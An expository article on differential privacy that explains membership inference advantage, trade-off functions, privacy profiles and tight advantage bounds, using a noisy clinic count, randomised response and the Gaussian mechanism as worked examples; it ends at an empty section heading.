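# Membership inference advantage as a measure of privacy risk under differential privacy

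## The membership test and how it is scored

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. It applies to a *mechanism*, a randomised procedure that turns a dataset into an output, such as a noisy statistic or a trained machine-learning model. Cynthia Dwork and her co-authors introduced the idea in 2006, and Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have since adopted it. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) contrasts this success with earlier failures, in which organisations released "anonymised" data, including AOL's search logs and the Netflix Challenge dataset, and outsiders repeatedly identified people in it.

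Researchers usually describe the strength of a differential privacy guarantee with two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), but a patient or census respondent can learn little from them about their own risk. Researchers therefore often restate the guarantee in terms of a membership inference attack, in which someone looks at the output and tries to tell whether a given person's record was in the dataset. The membership inference advantage scores the best such attack from 0, where the attacker does no better than guessing, to 1, where the attacker is always right. *Record* here means all the data that one person contributes. Machine-learning papers sometimes use the word for a single training example, and a guarantee about examples protects a person less if that person supplied many of them.

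Membership inference was first demonstrated on genomic data in the late 2000s and against machine-learning models in 2017, according to *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020). Knowing that someone is in a dataset can reveal sensitive information about them, because the people in a dataset often share a trait. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model trained on the clinical records of patients with an infectious disease, where anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person was infected.

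### The test

Suppose a clinic for one such disease wants to publish how many of its patients are over sixty. To protect them, it adds random noise to the true count. The noise is 0 with probability 0.4, +1 or −1 with probability 0.2 each, and +2 or −2 with probability 0.1 each. The attacker wants to know whether Maria, who is over sixty, is a patient there.

The attacker has the records of all the other patients, so he knows that exactly 40 of them are over sixty. He also knows Maria's age and the noise probabilities. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) describes the same attacker, who has complete information on everyone else and knows the target's attributes, but doesn't know whether she is in the data. If Maria is not a patient, the true count is 40 and the clinic will publish a number from 38 to 42. If she is, the true count is 41 and the clinic will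 publish a number from 39 to 43. The attacker reads the number and answers "member" or "not a member".

The dataset with Maria and the dataset without her are *neighbouring datasets* because they differ in one record. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez et al., 2025) describes two conventions. Under the add-remove convention, one dataset has a record that the other lacks, and under the replace-one convention, both have the same size and one record differs. The choice can change the numbers. For example, if a mechanism adds up values between −1 and 1, an extra record moves the sum by at most 1, while replacing a record can move it by 2. The add-remove convention applies here unless replacement is stated.

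The membership test is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the output came from the dataset without Maria, and the alternative is that it came from the dataset with her. A test is any rule that turns the output into an answer. The rule may involve chance, such as tossing a coin when the output is 41.

### Right and wrong answers

Say the attacker is cautious and answers "member" only when the published number is 42 or more. Imagine that the clinic ran its mechanism 1,000 times with Maria in the data and 1,000 times without her. On average his answers would fall out like this:

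| | Maria in the data (1,000 runs) | Maria not in the data (1,000 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker answers "member" | 300 (right) | 100 (wrong) |
| Attacker answers "not a member" | 700 (wrong) | 900 (right) |

Each rate is a fraction of one column's total. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is how often he answers "member" when Maria is present, here 300 out of 1,000, or 0.3. The *false-negative rate*, written β, is how often he does not answer "member" when she is present, here 0.7. The *false-positive rate* (FPR), written α, is how often he answers "member" when she is absent, here 0.1.

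Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, introduced the membership advantage as a way of boiling these rates down. In their experiment someone trains a model on a random sample from a population and then flips a fair coin. On one side of the coin the attacker receives a record from the training data, on the other a fresh record from the population, and he must work out which. They define his advantage as twice his probability of being right, minus one. With a fair coin that probability, the *attack accuracy*, is the average of the TPR and one minus the FPR, so

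accuracy = ½ · TPR + ½ · (1 − FPR) = ½ + ½ · (TPR − FPR)

and the advantage is simply TPR − FPR. The cautious attacker at the clinic has an advantage of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. He is right in 1,200 of 2,000 runs, an accuracy of 0.6, which is one half plus half of 0.2. The step from advantage to accuracy needs the fair coin, which Jayaraman and her colleagues' hospital example, a list of patients admitted in an epidemic set against the rest of the city, plainly does not fit.

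Subtracting the FPR stops an attacker from scoring well by calling every record a member, since his TPR and FPR would both be 1 and his advantage would be 0. Yeom and colleagues wanted the score to measure only what an attacker learns from the model, so they draw the non-member from the whole population, not just from people outside the training data. Otherwise an attacker could gain an advantage without looking at the model, by working out which records were more likely to be in the sample.

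This attacker can do better by being less cautious. If he answers "member" at 41 or more, his TPR rises to 0.7 and his FPR to 0.3, for an advantage of 0.4. At 40 or more, the rates are 0.9 and 0.7, and the advantage drops back to 0.2. No rule gives an advantage above 0.4. Each output he adds to his "member" list raises his TPR by its probability with Maria in the data and his FPR by its probability without her. He should therefore list exactly the outputs that are more likely with her than without her, which are 41, 42 and 43.

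From here on, *advantage* means the largest value of TPR − FPR over all tests and, unless stated otherwise, over all neighbouring datasets. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) uses the same definition, while Yeom and colleagues' original averages over random datasets and records. The advantage against one named record can be lower than this maximum. At the clinic, a patient under sixty does not change the count, so the attacker's advantage against her is 0, but the mechanism's advantage is still 0.4. Differential privacy always takes the worst case over datasets and records, regardless of how common that case is.

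### The trade-off function

An attacker's best rule depends on what he minds getting wrong. A blackmailer who will act on a single name wants few false positives, whereas someone drawing up a long list of suspects may tolerate many. To cover all of them, Dong and colleagues use the *trade-off function*. For two output distributions P (record absent) and Q (record present), it gives the smallest false-negative rate that any test can reach at each false-positive rate:

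T(P, Q)(α) = the smallest β among all tests with FPR at most α

For the clinic, the thresholds give several points on the curve. At 43 or more, the attacker has no false positives and misses Maria in 90% of runs. The false positive and false negative rates are 0.1 and 0.7 at 42 or more, 0.3 and 0.3 at 41 or more, and 0.7 and 0.1 at 40 or more. Straight lines connect these points, because the attacker can reach any point between two rules by choosing between them at random. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, shows that he cannot do better than this kind of rule, which ranks outputs by how much likelier they are with the record than without it.

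Dong and colleagues prove that a function on the interval from 0 to 1 is the trade-off function of some pair of distributions exactly when it has the following properties, continuity aside:

- It is non-increasing. Permission to make more false accusations cannot force an attacker to miss more members.
- It is convex, which means that it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points. This follows from the coin toss between two rules.
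- It is at most 1 − α. An attacker who ignores the output and answers "member" at random with probability α has a false-negative rate of 1 − α, and the best test is at least as good as that.

The line 1 − α therefore stands for perfect privacy, and the further a curve sags below it, the easier the attacker's job.

A mechanism M satisfies *f-differential privacy*, or f-DP, if for every pair of neighbouring datasets S and S′ the trade-off function T(M(S), M(S′)) lies on or above a given curve f. This means no test can distinguish any neighbouring pair better than f allows. Dong and colleagues put an individual named Alice in the null-hypothesis dataset, so rejecting the null means detecting her absence. It doesn't matter which dataset is the null hypothesis, since the guarantee must hold with the two datasets in either order.

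### Epsilon, delta and the privacy profile

The older and more common form of the guarantee does not mention tests. A mechanism M satisfies *(ε, δ)-differential privacy* if, for all neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every event E (any set of possible outputs),

Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ

The datasets are fixed, and the probabilities come only from the mechanism's randomness. Changing one record can raise the probability of any event to at most e^ε times its original value, plus δ. When ε and δ are both 0, the output has the same distribution whether or not the record is included.

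The clinic's mechanism meets this condition with e^ε = 2 (ε ≈ 0.69) and δ = 0.1. The published number is 41 or more with probability 0.7 if Maria is a patient and 0.3 if she is not, and 0.7 is exactly 2 × 0.3 + 0.1. The δ is needed because the number 43 can appear only if Maria is a patient, and multiplying a zero probability by e^ε still gives zero. A δ of 0.1 would be unacceptable in practice because, if Maria is a patient, one release in ten reveals this with certainty. Kulynych and colleagues, in their paper on noise calibration, put the usual choice of δ between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵, and the usual ε for machine-learning models of practical use between 2 and 10.

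A mechanism usually satisfies more than one pair (ε, δ). The clinic could also quote a smaller ε, with e^ε = 1.5, if it quoted a larger δ of 0.25. The *privacy profile* δ(ε) gives the smallest δ that the mechanism satisfies at each ε. The clinic's profile falls to 0.1 at ε ≈ 0.69 and stays there for all larger ε, again because of the number 43. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that the profile and the trade-off function carry the same information, and that reporting either in full is impractical. This is why people tend to publish a single pair, and why there is interest in a single number such as the advantage.

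### Why the attacker knows so much

Researchers assume an attacker who has the full records of everyone but the target, though few real attackers know nearly that much. They do so mostly because a guarantee that holds against an attacker who knows both output distributions does not depend on guesses about what real attackers know. The alternative, defending against each known attack in turn, would be endless, as Su (2024) remarks in *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy*.

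The strong attacker can do anything a less informed attacker can, by ignoring his extra knowledge. Suppose a second attacker at the clinic does not know the other patients and follows some rule for reading the published number. For each possible set of other patients, his rule has a TPR and an FPR, and the gap between them is at most the worst-case advantage. His overall gap is an average of these gaps, so it cannot exceed the worst-case advantage. Kulynych and colleagues add in their 2025 paper that the assumption of a strong attacker even covers one who has planted some of the data.

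The averaging step assumes that the other records look the same whether or not the target is in the data. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when they do not. If all the members come from one hospital and the non-members from elsewhere, an attacker who learns from the model which hospital supplied the data has learned a good deal about who is a member. Limiting the influence of any single record does not prevent this, because the records reveal the hospital collectively. The strong attacker would gain nothing from learning the hospital, because he already knows the other records. When Humphries and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to split datasets into members and non-members, so that members resembled each other, standard attacks could identify members perfectly even against models trained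 with differential privacy.

Some authors have concluded from cases like this that differential privacy implicitly assumes independent records, or assumes the strong attacker. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, reject both claims, and they seem right to. In their example, Ada and her son Byron both consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's health status affects the result through her own answer and through her son's, so the result may reveal more about her than ε suggests. Differential privacy limits the effect on the output of changing one data point, not what people can learn about Ada, and that limit holds however the data points are related and whatever the attacker knows. On this reading, the strong attacker is a way to interpret the guarantee, because an attacker who already knows everything except one record can learn only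 that record's effect from the output.

The other complaint is that the worst case is too pessimistic to be useful. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested this by training models on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, with a guarantee of ε = 2, and measuring how much privacy the models leaked to attackers of increasing power. The most powerful attackers could tamper with the training updates and see every intermediate model, and their success matched the theoretical limit. Attackers under realistic restrictions fell well short of it. The bound is therefore accurate for the attacker it describes, and nobody can lower it without assuming limits on what attackers can do. For most people in most datasets it overstates the danger, by an amount that can't be calculated from the guarantee alone.

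## Randomised response: the largest advantage that epsilon and delta allow

A mechanism's ε and δ determine the largest advantage that any attacker could have against it. The calculation is easiest to follow with a mechanism that gives a single yes-or-no answer.

Suppose someone telephones the clinic and asks whether Maria is a patient. The receptionist tells the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and otherwise gives the opposite answer. Statisticians devised this method, called *randomised response*, for surveys on embarrassing subjects, in which each respondent randomises their own answer. A "yes" then proves little about the person who gave it, but the researchers can still estimate the proportion of people whose true answer is "yes" because they know the probability of a false answer.

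At ε = 1 the receptionist tells the truth with probability 0.731 and lies with probability 0.269. The first probability is e ≈ 2.718 times the second, so adding or removing Maria's record changes the probability of either answer by exactly that factor. No other patient's record affects the answer. The mechanism therefore satisfies (1, 0)-differential privacy.

### One advantage, computed three ways

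The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The receptionist says "yes" with probability 0.731 if Maria is a patient and 0.269 if she is not, a difference of 0.462. For "no" the difference is the same with the sign reversed. The other two events, "either answer" and "neither answer", have the same probability in both cases, so the total variation distance is 0.462.

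The trade-off function gives the same number. An attacker who never answers "member" has a false-positive rate of 0 and a false-negative rate of 1. If he believes the receptionist, both rates are 0.269. If he always answers "member", they are 1 and 0. Straight lines between these three points make up the trade-off function f. At a false-positive rate α of 0.269, the perfect-privacy line 1 − α is at 0.731 and f is at 0.269, a gap of 0.462. The gap is smaller on either side of this point.

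The last way to compute the advantage is from the privacy profile, δ(ε). At ε = 1 the receptionist's δ is 0, and at ε = 0.5 it is 0.731 − e^0.5 × 0.269, or about 0.29. At ε = 0 the factor e^0 is 1, so δ(0) = 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462.

For a general ε, the probability of the truth minus the probability of a lie is

advantage of randomised response = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

### Why the three always agree

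The agreement does not depend on there being only two answers. Take any neighbouring pair, and write P(o) for the probability of output o without the record and Q(o) for its probability with the record. (For continuous outputs, densities and integrals replace the probabilities and sums.) A test answers "member" with some probability φ(o) when it sees o, so

TPR − FPR = Σ φ(o) · (Q(o) − P(o)), summed over all outputs o

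The attacker maximises this sum by setting φ(o) to 1 where Q(o) > P(o) and to 0 where Q(o) < P(o). His best test therefore needs no randomness. He answers "member" on the set A of outputs that are more likely with the record, and his advantage is Q(A) − P(A). This advantage equals the total variation distance, because no other event has a larger difference in probability. His test is the Neyman–Pearson test with a threshold of 1 on the ratio Q(o)/P(o).

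Any test with false-positive rate α has a false-negative rate of at least f(α), so its TPR minus its FPR is at most 1 − α − f(α), the height of the gap between the line and the curve at α. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, some test achieves f(α) at each α, so the largest advantage equals the largest gap. Jayaraman and colleagues use the gap at a single α as the limit for an attacker who fixes the false-positive rate in advance. Ghazi and Issa (2023), in *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy*, describe the largest gap geometrically. A line of slope −1 that just touches the curve from below meets the vertical axis at 1 minus the total variation distance.

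For the privacy profile, set ε to 0 in the definition of differential privacy. The condition becomes

Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ

The smallest δ that makes this true for every event E is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two datasets, which is again the total variation distance. Swapping the datasets gives the same δ, because if an event is less likely under one dataset, its complement is more likely under that dataset by the same amount.

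This analysis covers one pair of datasets, and taking the largest value over all neighbouring pairs extends it to the whole mechanism. In *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms*, Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2022) include this maximum in a coin-toss game like Yeom's by letting the adversary choose the dataset and an extra record. The coin decides whether that record is used in training. The adversary's best possible advantage is the total variation distance between the distributions of models trained with and without that record.

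### Advantage as a guarantee in its own right

A mechanism therefore has an advantage of at most η exactly when it satisfies (0, η)-differential privacy. Ghazi and Issa recommend tracking η alongside ε and δ, not in place of them, because η alone is a poor guide to what happens when a mechanism runs more than once.

Suppose the attacker telephones the clinic twice at ε = 1 and the receptionist tosses a fresh coin each time. His advantage is still 0.462, because the confidence he gains when the two answers agree is exactly offset by having to guess when they differ. After three calls he can follow the majority, and his advantage rises to 0.644. It could rise much further under another mechanism with the same η. If that mechanism revealed the truth on 46.2% of calls and nothing on the rest, the attacker would need only one revealing call. Ghazi and Issa give the worst case for k uses as 1 −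 (1 − η)^k, which is 0.711 after two calls and 0.844 after three.

*Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes Ghazi and Issa's method as imposing both an (ε, δ) and a (0, η) constraint on every release. The combined limit is tighter than the one from ε and δ alone whenever η is smaller than the largest value those two parameters allow.

### The trade-off function of one (ε, δ) pair

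To find how large η can be for a given ε and δ, let E be the set of outputs on which the attacker answers "member". The definition of differential privacy, with the record's dataset on the left, limits his true positives:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The same definition, with the datasets swapped and applied to the outputs outside E, limits how often he can correctly clear a non-member:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · FNR + δ

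Write α for the FPR and β for the FNR, and solve both for β. The smallest β that they permit is

f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε α, e^(−ε)(1 − δ − α)}

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved that a mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if the error rates of every test on every neighbouring pair satisfy both inequalities. Wasserman and Zhou had already derived the inequalities from the definition for δ = 0.

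On a graph, f starts at a height of 1 − δ and falls steeply, with slope −e^ε. It then turns a corner and falls gently, with slope −e^(−ε), until it reaches 0 at α = 1 − δ. At the corner the two error rates are equal. Their common value is

α* = (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε)

With δ = 0 this is 1/(1 + e^ε), the form in which *Knockoffs Inference under Privacy Constraints* (2025) uses it, and also the probability that the receptionist lies. The gap below the line 1 − α grows until the corner and shrinks after it, so its largest value is 1 − 2α*. Substituting for α* gives the bound:

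advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)

Humphries and colleagues reach the same result by adding the two inequalities instead of drawing the curve. The sum is (1 + e^ε)(FPR + FNR) ≥ 2(1 − δ). The advantage is 1 − (FPR + FNR), so this inequality bounds it from above.

### When the shortcut works

Kulynych and colleagues use 1 − 2α*, where f(α*) = α*, for trade-off functions in general. This formula requires f to be symmetric, meaning that its curve stays the same when the two error rates are swapped.

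Suppose the clinic puts Maria's name on its website with probability 0.5 if she is a patient, and never otherwise. An attacker who answers "member" when he sees the name has a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0, so his advantage is 0.5, and no test does better. The trade-off function of this pair, with Maria's absence as the null hypothesis, is f(α) = 0.5 · (1 − α). It equals α at α* = 1/3, so the shortcut gives an advantage of 0.333. The shortcut measures the gap only at α*, so it can understate the risk when the curve is asymmetric, but it never overstates it.

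With a symmetric curve this can't happen. If the gap is largest where the error rates are a and b, it is equally large where they are b and a. Because the curve is convex, the gap is at least as large halfway between those points, where the two rates are equal. Differential privacy must hold with the datasets in either order, so an analyst can always describe a mechanism's guarantee with a symmetric curve. For the clinic's website that curve is f(α) = 0.5 − α, which reaches zero at α = 0.5. It gives α* = 0.25 and the correct advantage of 0.5.

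### Mechanisms that reach the bound

At δ = 0 the bound is (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is the advantage against randomised response. Nobody can prove a smaller bound for all mechanisms with a given ε, because this one would break it. For larger δ, Kairouz and colleagues use a mechanism with four possible outputs. In the clinic's terms, the receptionist reveals the truth, and makes clear that it is the truth, with probability δ, and uses randomised response the rest of the time. The advantage is then

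δ + (1 − δ)(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

and a line of algebra turns this into the bound.

A mechanism with δ = 0 reaches the bound only if every output is exactly e^ε times as likely under one dataset as under the other. Some useful mechanisms do this. For example, the clinic could add geometric noise to a count. This is whole-number noise whose probability falls by a factor of e^ε with each step away from zero. Kairouz and colleagues show that, to an attacker, the published count is then equivalent to a randomised response. The Laplace mechanism uses a continuous version of the same noise, but a published value between the two possible counts is weaker evidence, so the advantage is smaller. Ghazi and Issa calculate it as 1 − e^(−ε/2), which is 0.393 at ε = 1, against a bound of 0.462.

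The bound also depends on which pair of ε and δ the publisher quotes. The clinic's noisy count of patients over sixty, where the noise never exceeds 2, has an advantage of 0.4. With e^ε = 2 and δ = 0.1, the bound is (2 − 1 + 0.2)/3 = 0.4, which equals the advantage, and e^ε = 1.5 with δ = 0.25 gives the same result. The clinic could also truthfully quote e^ε = 4 and δ = 0.1, since its δ never falls below 0.1 however large ε is, and a reader would then calculate a bound of 0.64.

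### The earlier bounds

Yeom and colleagues gave the first bound on the advantage, e^ε − 1, for mechanisms with δ = 0. The TPR is at most e^ε times the FPR, so the difference between them is at most (e^ε − 1) times the FPR, and the FPR is at most 1. Replacing the FPR with 1 makes the bound loose, because an attacker whose FPR is 1 has no advantage. When ε is greater than ln 2, or about 0.69, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible advantage, and so rules nothing out.

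Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, started from the same limit on true positives but set the TPR, rather than the FPR, to its maximum of 1. They obtained 1 − e^(−ε) + δe^(−ε), which never exceeds 1 but is still too high. When δ is 0, for example, it allows for an attacker who identifies every member while accusing only a fraction e^(−ε) of non-members. The inequality for non-members rules this out, because an attacker who misses no members must also accuse every non-member. Using both inequalities together gives the largest advantage that ε and δ allow.

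The table shows the three bounds at δ = 0 and the attack accuracy that corresponds to the tight bound when members and non-members are equally likely.

| ε | Yeom's bound: e^ε − 1 | Erlingsson's bound: 1 − e^(−ε) | Tight bound: (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 1.718 | 0.632 | 0.462 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 6.389 | 0.865 | 0.762 | 0.881 |
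| 8 | 2,980 | 0.9997 | 0.9993 | 0.9997 |

The accuracy column is the probability that the receptionist tells the truth, since the best attack is to believe her. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) gives the general form, which includes δ, as (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1). A δ of 10⁻⁵ would change none of the tight bounds in the table at the precision shown.

At small ε, both older bounds are about twice the tight bound. At ε = 8, the tight bound is hardly better than Erlingsson's, and neither is of much use, since the receptionist would lie only about once in 3,000 calls. Values of ε this large are common in machine learning, but the mechanisms used there, chiefly those with Gaussian noise, often have a true advantage far below the bound.

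The choice of bound also matters when using an attack's measured advantage to find a lower bound on ε. Erlingsson and colleagues rearranged their formula to show that an attack with advantage γ implies an ε of at least ln((1 − δ)/(1 − γ)). The tight bound gives ln((1 + γ − 2δ)/(1 − γ)). Given the exact advantage against randomised response at ε = 1, the older formula gives only 0.62, while the tight one gives 1. In one of Erlingsson and colleagues' experiments, on a classifier trained on shopping records with a guarantee of ε = 1, the attack caught 5.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. That implies an ε of at least 0.006 by their formula and 0.012 by the tight one. Most of the gap between 0.012 and 1 must come from the weakness of the attack or slack in the privacy analysis, since the conversion from advantage to ε can no longer account for it.

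### Who proved it, and for which attacker

Kairouz and colleagues proved the tight bound in an appendix, as a statement about total variation distance, to illustrate their graphical method. Their paper was not about membership inference against machine-learning models. Humphries and colleagues stated the bound in 2020 as a limit on membership advantage. They proved it for an attacker who knows every record but one, and also for Yeom's experiment, where the records are independent and the attacker knows only the population they come from.

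The attacker's measured advantage against the same mechanism can depend on the choice of experiment. Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and Strufe (2024), in *Analysis and Measurement of Attack Resilience of Differential Privacy*, consider an attacker who knows that the missing record is one of two candidates. In Yeom's experiment, the non-member is a fresh random draw from the same two candidates, so half the time it is identical to the record used in training. The attacker's advantage is then exactly half of what it would be if the experimenter always chose the other candidate.

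The bound also requires ε and the advantage to use the same definition of neighbouring datasets. Humphries and colleagues define neighbours by replacing a record, but their derivation never uses this, so the formula also holds when neighbours differ by adding or removing a record. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so Mahloujifar and colleagues convert an add-remove advantage to a replacement advantage by doubling it, and warn that the result can exceed 1. When δ is 0, doubling ε and applying the bound again gives a tighter limit. For an add-remove guarantee of ε = 1, doubling the advantage bound of 0.462 gives 0.924, while applying the bound with ε = 2 gives 0.762.

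## The Gaussian mechanism: the advantage from the whole trade-off function

The bound on the advantage from ε and δ is exact for randomised response and close for Laplace noise. For Gaussian noise, which most private machine learning uses, the bound can be so loose that it rules out almost no value of the advantage, even though the true advantage can be calculated in one line.

### The best attack on Gaussian noise

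Suppose the clinic now adds normal (Gaussian) noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to its count of patients over sixty. The attacker still knows that the true count is 40 without Maria and 41 with her. He subtracts 40 from the published number and divides by σ. The result, x, follows the standard normal distribution if Maria is absent, and the same bell curve shifted up by 1/σ if she is present. For any statistic, the shift is at most

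μ = sensitivity / σ

where the *sensitivity* is the largest change that one record can make to the statistic. If the output is a list of numbers, the sensitivity is the straight-line distance between the two possible true lists, and the formula stays the same, because noise in other directions tells the attacker nothing.

Dong and colleagues call a mechanism μ-Gaussian differentially private, or μ-GDP, if detecting a record is at least as hard as telling from a single draw whether it came from a standard normal distribution or one shifted by μ. A mechanism can satisfy this without Gaussian noise. For the Gaussian mechanism the guarantee is exact, because the best attack reaches the limit at every false-positive rate when the statistics of two neighboring datasets differ by the full sensitivity.

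The value x is e^(μx − μ²/2) times as likely with the record as without it. This ratio rises with x, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the best tests are simple thresholds: answer "member" when x is above some t. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The error rates are then

FPR = 1 − Φ(t) and FNR = Φ(t − μ)

Solving the first equation for t and putting the result into the second gives the trade-off function:

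f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

To maximise his advantage, the attacker answers "member" whenever the output is more likely with the record than without it, which here means whenever x is above μ/2. By symmetry, both error rates then equal Φ(−μ/2), so

advantage = 2Φ(μ/2) − 1

If the clinic uses σ = 1, then μ = 1 and the attacker's threshold is a published count of 40.5. He is wrong 30.9% of the time whether or not Maria is a patient, and his advantage is 0.383. When μ is small, the advantage is roughly 0.4 times μ. Dong and colleagues describe μ = 0.5 (advantage 0.197) as reasonably private, μ = 1 (advantage 0.383) as borderline and μ = 3 (advantage 0.866) as basically non-private.

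Unlike the advantage, μ is easy to extend from one release to several. If the clinic publishes the count twice with fresh noise, the attacker can average the two numbers, which shrinks the noise by a factor of √2. This raises μ from 1 to 1.41 and his advantage from 0.383 to 0.520. Someone who knew only that each release had an advantage of 0.383 would have to allow for 0.619, the worst case over all mechanisms. μ is also easy to extend to groups, since Dong and colleagues prove that a μ-GDP mechanism is kμ-GDP for a group of k records. If a guarantee of μ = 0.5 covers single training examples and one person supplied four of them, that person's μ could be as high as 2, with an advantage of 0.683.

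### The privacy profile

For a given ε, the smallest valid δ is the largest value of TPR − e^ε · FPR that any test can reach, because the definition of differential privacy requires the TPR to be at most e^ε · FPR + δ. An attacker who wanted to maximise this quantity would answer "member" only when the output was more than e^ε times as likely with the record as without it. For Gaussian noise, that means when x is above ε/μ + μ/2. Substituting this threshold into the two error rates gives

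δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

The first term is the TPR of that test, and the second is e^ε times its FPR. At ε = 0, the threshold is μ/2 and δ(0) equals the advantage.

Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, proved that Gaussian noise satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if δ is at least this large. Until then, the standard recipe was to set σ to the sensitivity times √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, which is valid only for ε below 1. Its proof in effect kept the first term and dropped the second, so it ignored the attacker's false accusations. At ε = 0 the first term alone is at least one half however much noise the clinic adds, so this kind of proof could never show that the advantage is below one half. Even at ordinary settings such as ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the old recipe requires a σ of 9.7 times the sensitivity, whereas the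 exact condition requires about 7.0. In Balle and Wang's experiments, the exact calculation reduced the noise variance by at least a third.

### Tangent lines

The step from trade-off function to profile works for any mechanism. A test with false-positive rate α has a TPR of at most 1 − f(α), so

δ(ε) = the largest value of 1 − f(α) − e^ε · α over all α

Dong and colleagues write this as δ(ε) = 1 + f\*(−e^ε), where f\* is the *convex conjugate* of f. For a slope y, f\*(y) is the largest value of yα − f(α) over all α.

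On a graph with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the false-negative rate on the vertical axis, the line of slope −e^ε that touches the trade-off curve from below meets the vertical axis at 1 − δ(ε). The point of contact corresponds to the test that the attacker would choose for this ε. If the curve is symmetric, the mirror image of the line, with slope −e^(−ε), also touches the curve and meets the horizontal axis at 1 − δ(ε). These two lines form the steep and shallow sides of the trade-off function for a single (ε, δ) pair.

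To go back from the profile to f, draw the two lines for every ε from 0 upwards. At each α, f is the height of the highest line. No information disappears in either direction, provided that the whole profile is available. (For an asymmetric curve, the profile must include negative values of ε as well.)

For the clinic's mechanism with μ = 1, the curve runs from the top-left corner of the graph to the bottom-right corner and comes closest to the origin at its balanced point, (0.309, 0.309). The two lines for ε = 0 are the same line, which has slope −1, touches the curve at the balanced point and meets each axis at 0.617, which is 1 minus the advantage.

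At δ = 10⁻⁵, the smallest valid ε is 4.38. The steep line falls almost vertically from just below the top-left corner, and the shallow line runs almost flat along the bottom. They cross at (0.012, 0.012), very close to the origin, where an attacker would make no mistakes. The real curve is far above this crossing. At a false-positive rate of 1.2%, the best possible test misses 89% of members, but the pair (ε, δ) alone guarantees only that every test misses at least 1.2%.

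### What one pair leaves out

The steep line for ε = 4.38 touches the curve at a very unusual test, in which the attacker answers "member" only if the published count is above 44.88. The count exceeds this threshold in about one in 19,000 releases if Maria is a patient, and about one in 1.9 million if she is not. The (ε, δ) pair is exact for this test and its mirror image, but it overstates the attacker's power for every test in between.

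The table lists several (ε, δ) pairs for the clinic's mechanism, each with the smallest δ that holds for its ε. The last column gives the tight bound on the advantage, (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1), for each pair. The true advantage is 0.383 in every row.

| ε | δ | Largest advantage consistent with the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.383 | 0.383 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.530 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.767 |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 0.905 |
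| 4.38 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.975 |
| 5.77 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.994 |

The bound gets looser as δ gets smaller, but good practice is to choose a small δ, because a mechanism with δ = 0.1 might publish the records of one patient in ten. Gaussian noise never does this, since any number it produces is possible with or without the record. With Gaussian noise, a large δ at a small ε only reflects the ordinary overlap of two bell curves. A reader who sees a single (ε, δ) pair can't tell which kind of mechanism it describes and has to assume the worse one.

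The gap is just as wide at the values common in machine learning. A Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has μ = 1.67 and an advantage of about 0.60, while the (ε, δ) pair alone allows an advantage of up to 0.999. If a fair coin decides membership, the best attacker against this mechanism is right about 80% of the time, whereas the pair alone would allow one who is right about 99.97% of the time.

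The pair is much more accurate at very low false-positive rates. For μ = 1 and a false-positive rate of 10⁻⁵, the pair with ε = 4.38 gives an upper bound of 0.08% on the share of members the attacker can catch, and the true maximum is 0.055%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the bound is 80% and the true maximum is 9.2%. The advantage depends on the middle of the curve, where a pair with a small δ is least informative.

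Comparing ε values quoted at different δ can rank mechanisms in the wrong order. Kulynych notes in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!* that a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 6 can be less private than one with ε = 8. If the first ε is for δ = 10⁻⁵ and the second for δ = 10⁻⁹, the values of μ are 1.31 and 1.26, and the advantages are 0.488 and 0.471. Researchers often set δ according to the size of the dataset, so this problem routinely arises when comparing papers that use different datasets.

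### The proposal to publish μ

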